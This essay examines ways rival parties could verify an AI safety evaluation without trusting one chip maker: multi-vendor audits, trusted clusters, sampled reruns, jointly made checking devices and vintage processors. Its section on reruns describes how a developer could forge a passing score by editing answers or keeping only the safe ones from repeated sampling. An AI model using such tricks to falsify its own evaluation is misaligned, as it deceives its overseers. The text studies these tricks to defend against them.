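On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked the company to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof. In its statement (given in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*), the regulator cited unnamed American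 experts who said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any such feature. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Chinese officials seem to have been unconvinced by NVIDIA's response. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they had discouraged companies from using the H20,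 most strongly for government and national security work.

The Clipper example gives NVIDIA a good reason not to want a backdoor, but it can't show that none exists. Showing that would require the design files, the firmware source and a comparison with finished chips, and neither side appears to have published any of these.

The dispute has since become harder to settle. According to TRT World, NVIDIA's location-checking software relies on the confidential-computing functions of its newest GPUs, and an evaluator needs the same functions for attestation. Congress may also make tracking compulsory. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI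 chips sent abroad.

The act's supporters say it doesn't require a kill switch, and Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause from the bill to that effect. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That bill could legally require a feature that NVIDIA called unacceptable in 2025.

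Unlike tracking or remote shutdown, a backdoor that let someone read memory or use the attestation key could make it possible both to falsify a score and to copy a model's weights. A Chinese party has no way to rule out such a backdoor. An American party would have the same doubts about Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips.

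### Running the audit on several vendors' chips

If the parties can't agree on one manufacturer, they can run the same audit on chips from several and accept a pass only if every machine signs it. Each party then needs to trust only one of the manufacturers. This is especially useful when the manufacturers are in rival countries, because companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei are unlikely to conspire to help one developer pass a test.

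Suppose that each of *k* vendors' machines is compromised with probability *p*, independently of the others. A pass can be forged only if all *k* are compromised, which has probability *p*ᵏ. The weights or the tests leak if even one is compromised, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table uses *p* = 5%, chosen only for illustration.

| Vendors | Chance of a forged pass | Chance of a leak |
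|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

With three vendors, a forged pass is 400 times less likely than with one, but a leak is almost three times as likely. Requiring all three to agree also lets a single compromised machine block an honest pass. If the parties accept two signatures out of three, one machine can't block an honest pass, but the chance of a forged pass rises to 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.7%.

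The method therefore suits models whose weights are already public, since only the tests can leak. An evaluator could limit that leak by giving each machine a third of the questions, but each answer would then depend on a single vendor, and a compromised machine could falsify a third of the score. The weights can't easily be split this way because each machine needs the whole model.

These figures also depend on the vendors failing independently, which is doubtful. Suppose there is an additional probability *q* that something all the machines share compromises every one of them. The chance of a forged pass becomes

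*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ.

If *q* is only 1%, three vendors give about 1.01% instead of 0.0125%, and adding more vendors barely helps.

AI chips have many suppliers in common. NVIDIA ordered H20 chips from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by DW, and the Taiwanese foundry also makes AMD's AI accelerators and Google's TPUs. Even a Chinese chip may depend on the same suppliers. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding TSMC silicon in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which also supply NVIDIA. A shared memory supplier matters because the H100 doesn't encrypt data in the GPU's own memory, so a malicious memory chip could access the model's weights. A flaw in a shared design block such as Caliptra would be present in every product that contains it.

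TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD servers, so a developer that hosts all three machines could attack them one after another. The evaluator should therefore vary the operators and buildings as well as the chips.

The developer would also have to make its model run on every vendor's hardware, which can take months if the model's software depends on one company's chips. Rounding differences would change a few answers, so the parties would need to agree in advance how much the scores may differ.

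### Watching AI chips from outside

Baker and colleagues argue that hardware security is hardest to achieve when the same chip both does the work and attests to it, because the design must then trade security against speed. A separate checking device can be slow and simple, and the parties can add it to chips they already own.

Two kinds of device can help check the work an operator declares. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips, for comparison with the declared work. An analogue sensor records power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, which can reveal that the chips did more computing than the operator declared.

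Both parties have to trust these devices, because a tap with a hidden transmitter would be an ideal spying tool. Baker and colleagues suggest that everyone use one simple, open design that both sides vet and perhaps develop together. The developer could scan each device for additions, take apart a random sample and keep the devices disconnected from the internet. The evaluator could use its own suppliers and put the devices in tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors check at random.

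The taps that capture the most traffic are the hardest to build. Traffic between AI chips runs through proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chips, so a tap that captured all the traffic would require a redesign. A tap further from the chips captures less. If the traffic is encrypted, reading it requires sharing the key, which weakens the protection of the weights.

Baker and colleagues consider these methods most useful where a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter. Such an amount may be acceptable under a treaty on large training runs, but in an evaluation, a few operations are enough to change a failed score to a pass, and no power meter would detect them. A tap is more useful there for recording the prompts and answers at the server's network port, so that someone can check the answers later on another machine.

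### A cluster that one side supplies and the other surrounds

The parties can also do without a manufacturer they both trust by dividing control of a room. In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the evaluator supplies, guards and operates the chips and other equipment. The developer controls the space around them. It monitors every connection to the outside, blocks radio signals with a metal enclosure and searches people as they leave.

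Each party then depends mainly on things it controls. The developer doesn't have to trust the evaluator's chips to keep its weights secret, because even a chip with a backdoor can't send them anywhere. The evaluator can buy chips from a source it trusts, and the developer can't attach an interposer to them. Someone could still bribe a guard or an operator, but the developer already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

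How much the developer can lose depends on what leaves the room. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries about 9 bits of information. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter model in the Attestable Audits prototype, stored at 4 bits each, come to 32 billion bits, so leaking them through scores alone would take more than three billion tests. If the evaluator takes away all 500 answers at 2,000 characters each, about 8 million bits leave the room. That is a four-thousandth of the size of the weights, but enough to hold a password or a confidential instruction. The developer should let out only the score, or review the answers before they leave if the evaluator can accept that.

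The evaluator has to protect its tests from the developer, whose staff control the surrounding space. Those staff may watch the operators' screens, and radio signals from the machines could carry the questions to a receiver in the next room. Operators therefore shouldn't display the questions, and the evaluator needs to inspect the shielding too.

A trusted cluster protects the developer less well against a false result. The evaluator runs the machines, so a dishonest evaluator could report a failure that never happened, and the developer can't repeat the test because it doesn't have the questions. One remedy is to leave a sealed copy of the weights, tests and answers in the room, so that a third party can check them if the developer disputes the result.

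*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". It says that work on mutually trusted data centres must start early, and that most of the mechanisms it examines need years of research and development first.

Scher and Thiergart had in mind a treaty under which states would rerun parts of each other's training, with well-resourced governments trying to cheat. An evaluation needs much less. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. At $30,000 per GPU, they would cost $240,000. Two cooperating companies could probably equip a room in months. For hostile states, agreeing on the building, the guards and the shielding could well take as long as Scher and Thiergart expect.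 They also suggest that more physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, and a trusted cluster makes that substitution on a small scale.

### Rerunning answers on different hardware

The parties can check an evaluation with fewer resources by repeating part of it on a second kind of chip. The original machine publishes a hash of every answer before anyone knows which answers will be checked. The evaluator then picks some answers at random, and the second machine tests whether the declared model would have produced them.

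Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions safely and needs 90% to pass. A forger has to change at least 50 answers, or one in ten. By the same arithmetic as for sampling chips, checking 29 answers at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the changed answers.

The second machine can read the recorded answer and calculate how likely the declared model was to produce each word at that point. An answer from a different model will usually contain words to which the declared model assigns a low probability. The second machine shouldn't write its own answer and compare the two, because one word changed by rounding can alter every word after it.

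A developer could get around this by asking its own model each question many times and recording only the safe answers, all of which the model did produce. To prevent this, the parties should agree in advance on the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The second machine can then check that the recorded words match the ones those numbers should produce, except for a few close choices that rounding could change.

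Baker and colleagues propose that the developer convert its code to run on the evaluator's hardware. A hidden circuit in the original chips could then make only slight changes to the results without being noticed, and none if the program always gives exactly the same output. If the developer can't convert the code, the evaluator could imitate the original chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would be around 10,000 times slower. The GPU in the Attestable Audits trial produced 202 tokens a second. At one 10,000th of that speed, a 100-token answer would take about 83 minutes, so the evaluator could run a few spot checks but not a full test.

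The evaluator can also rerun the work on the same kind of AI chip, with trusted processors and network equipment around it. This blocks many attacks from the rest of the server, though it doesn't remove a backdoor in the AI chip itself.

Rerunning, like using several vendors, creates another place from which the weights and tests could leak. It is therefore safest inside a trusted cluster, where only the verdict has to leave.

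### Making the checking device together

Trusted clusters work only where both parties can send people. If both parties watched a device being made, they could both trust it wherever it went. The FlexHEG reports propose making the guarantee processors beside AI chips, and their sealed enclosures, this way. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such a processor could, for example, save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

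A joint production run might go as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a small public design and an older manufacturing process, so that an electron microscope can image the finished chip.
2. Each side checks the layout on its own computers, and both sign the hash of the file that goes to the foundry.
3. Inspectors from both sides watch the foundry make the masks and wafers, and seal the wafers whenever they leave the production line.
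4. Each side picks finished chips at random to photograph and destroy.
5. The remaining chips generate their keys with both sides present, and each side keeps its own list of the public keys.
6. Technicians assemble the enclosures under the same supervision, and each side takes a random sample of them apart.

Supervision makes the samples much more informative, because a foundry that wanted to alter only a few chips would need a second set of masks or a chance to swap wafers, and the inspectors are there to prevent both. The inspectors can't see altered doping by watching a machine, so they would still depend on the photographs and electrical tests to detect it.

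The foundry may object to foreign inspectors because its methods are trade secrets. An older process is less sensitive and therefore easier to open to inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear arms control has handled a similar problem for decades by having the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

A more basic limit is that the parties supervise the manufacture of only the guarantee processor, while the AI chip next to it still comes from an ordinary factory. The processor can observe the chip only from outside, so if the chip falsified an answer internally, the processor would record the false answer. The parties would still have to rerun a sample of the computations elsewhere.

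The processor's power over the AI chip could also revive the dispute over kill switches. Some FlexHEG designs can disable a chip that breaks the agreed rules, which is close to what the Chinese regulator suspected NVIDIA of building. Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker arrangement for licensed chips, in which the chips' owner grants the licences and the other side can see every request but can't refuse any. An evaluation doesn't need even this much control, so its guarantee processor could have no connection that could switch off the AI chip, and inspectors could confirm this by examining the board.

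In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. They did not predict that anyone would fund the work. Two years later, nobody appears to have announced a finished device from a jointly supervised production run.

### What nuclear inspectors built

Arms-control researchers have been working on this kind of mistrust for much longer. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead before the owner dismantles it. Measuring the radiation would help, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets about the weapon's design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, keeps the data inside and shows only whether the object passed. The owner worries that the device will leak the data, and the inspector worries that it will pass any object.

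The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working on the problem together in 2007. Engineers from both countries designed and built prototype information barriers that were simple enough for each side to examine. The devices measured gamma rays and showed the result as a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles: Norwegians played the weapon's owners and British staff played the inspectors. A source of cobalt-60, a common radioactive material, stood in for the warhead.

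The exercise is good evidence that two governments with different secrets can agree on a device and use it under inspection. It is weaker evidence about security, because the UK and Norway are allies and neither was trying to cheat. Inspectors also need to know that the unit used on the warhead matches the agreed design, and the warhead's owner may never let them take that unit away. A common proposal is to prepare several identical units, from which the inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. An evaluator could choose its guarantee processors in the same way.

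Moritz Kütt, Malte Göttsche and Alexander Glaser later built an information barrier from a cheap modern circuit board and open-source software. Anyone could read the software, but the board's processor was too complex for an inspector to check fully. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser proposed using vintage electronics instead. They built a prototype around the 6502, an 8-bit processor from 1975 used in the Apple II home computer, and tested it with ordinary radioactive sources.

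Parties that do not trust the same manufacturer can use an old chip such as the 6502, a home-computer processor from the 1970s, when nobody had a reason to sabotage it to defeat weapons inspections decades later. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see with an optical microscope, and enthusiasts have already photographed and mapped them all. Each side can buy its own chips second-hand. A cheat could still put a new chip in an old package, so the parties should open a random sample. The memory and other parts also need to be just as old or just as easy to inspect.

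A processor like this, running at a million cycles a second, could check a 2,048-bit RSA signature in between five and six minutes. The check takes about 2.2 million single-byte multiplications, and each one takes around 150 clock cycles because the 6502 has no multiply instruction. Comparing a signed measurement with a reference value would take a fraction of a second.

The 6502 is far too limited to run a language model. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion multiplications per token, so each token would take two weeks. The weights would also need about 60,000 times the memory the processor can address directly. Even at an optimistic kilobyte a second, hashing the weights would take about 46 days, so a faster and less trustworthy chip would have to compute the hash.

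Each party can already check signatures on its own computer, so an old processor is useful mainly where both sides have to rely on one device, such as at the exit from a trusted cluster. A 6502 on the cluster's only outgoing line could pass on a nine-bit score and nothing else, and both sides could inspect it completely, but it couldn't verify that the score was correct.

### Comparing the options

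For a single high-stakes evaluation, the best starting point seems to be a trusted cluster in which a sample of the answers is rerun on a second kind of chip. This needs no new hardware, and neither party has to trust the other's preferred manufacturer. Parties who can't share a building would have to choose between using several vendors, which raises the risk of leaks, and waiting a long time for jointly made devices. The ratings and costs in the table are judgements, since nobody appears to have tested these options against each other.

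| Option | Protection of integrity | Protection of secrets | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same audit on several vendors' chips | Strong if the vendors fail independently, weak if they share a foundry or an operator | Weaker than with one vendor | Several servers, and adapting the model to each | The hardware is on sale |
| Network taps and analogue sensors | Can reveal large undeclared workloads, but not an edited score | Good only if both sides have vetted the devices and kept them offline | Low per device, high for design and vetting | Needs research, and new hardware for the best taps |
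| Trusted cluster | Strong for the evaluator, weaker for the developer | Strong if the shielding and searches work | About $240,000 for eight GPUs, plus the room and guards | Possible now on a small scale, years away between rival states |
| Rerunning a sample on different hardware | Good if the parties fix the random numbers in advance | Adds another place to leak from, unless done in a trusted cluster | Little computing, but possibly months of software work | Possible now for models that run on both kinds of chip |
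| Jointly supervised guarantee processors | Strong for the processor, limited for the AI chip beside it | Good if the processor can't transmit secretly | Probably millions of dollars for the first production run | Probably years away |
| Vintage processor as a checker | Strong for signatures and simple comparisons, none for the model's answers | Strong, because it can limit the output to a few bits | Low | Prototype for nuclear inspections, apparently none for AI |
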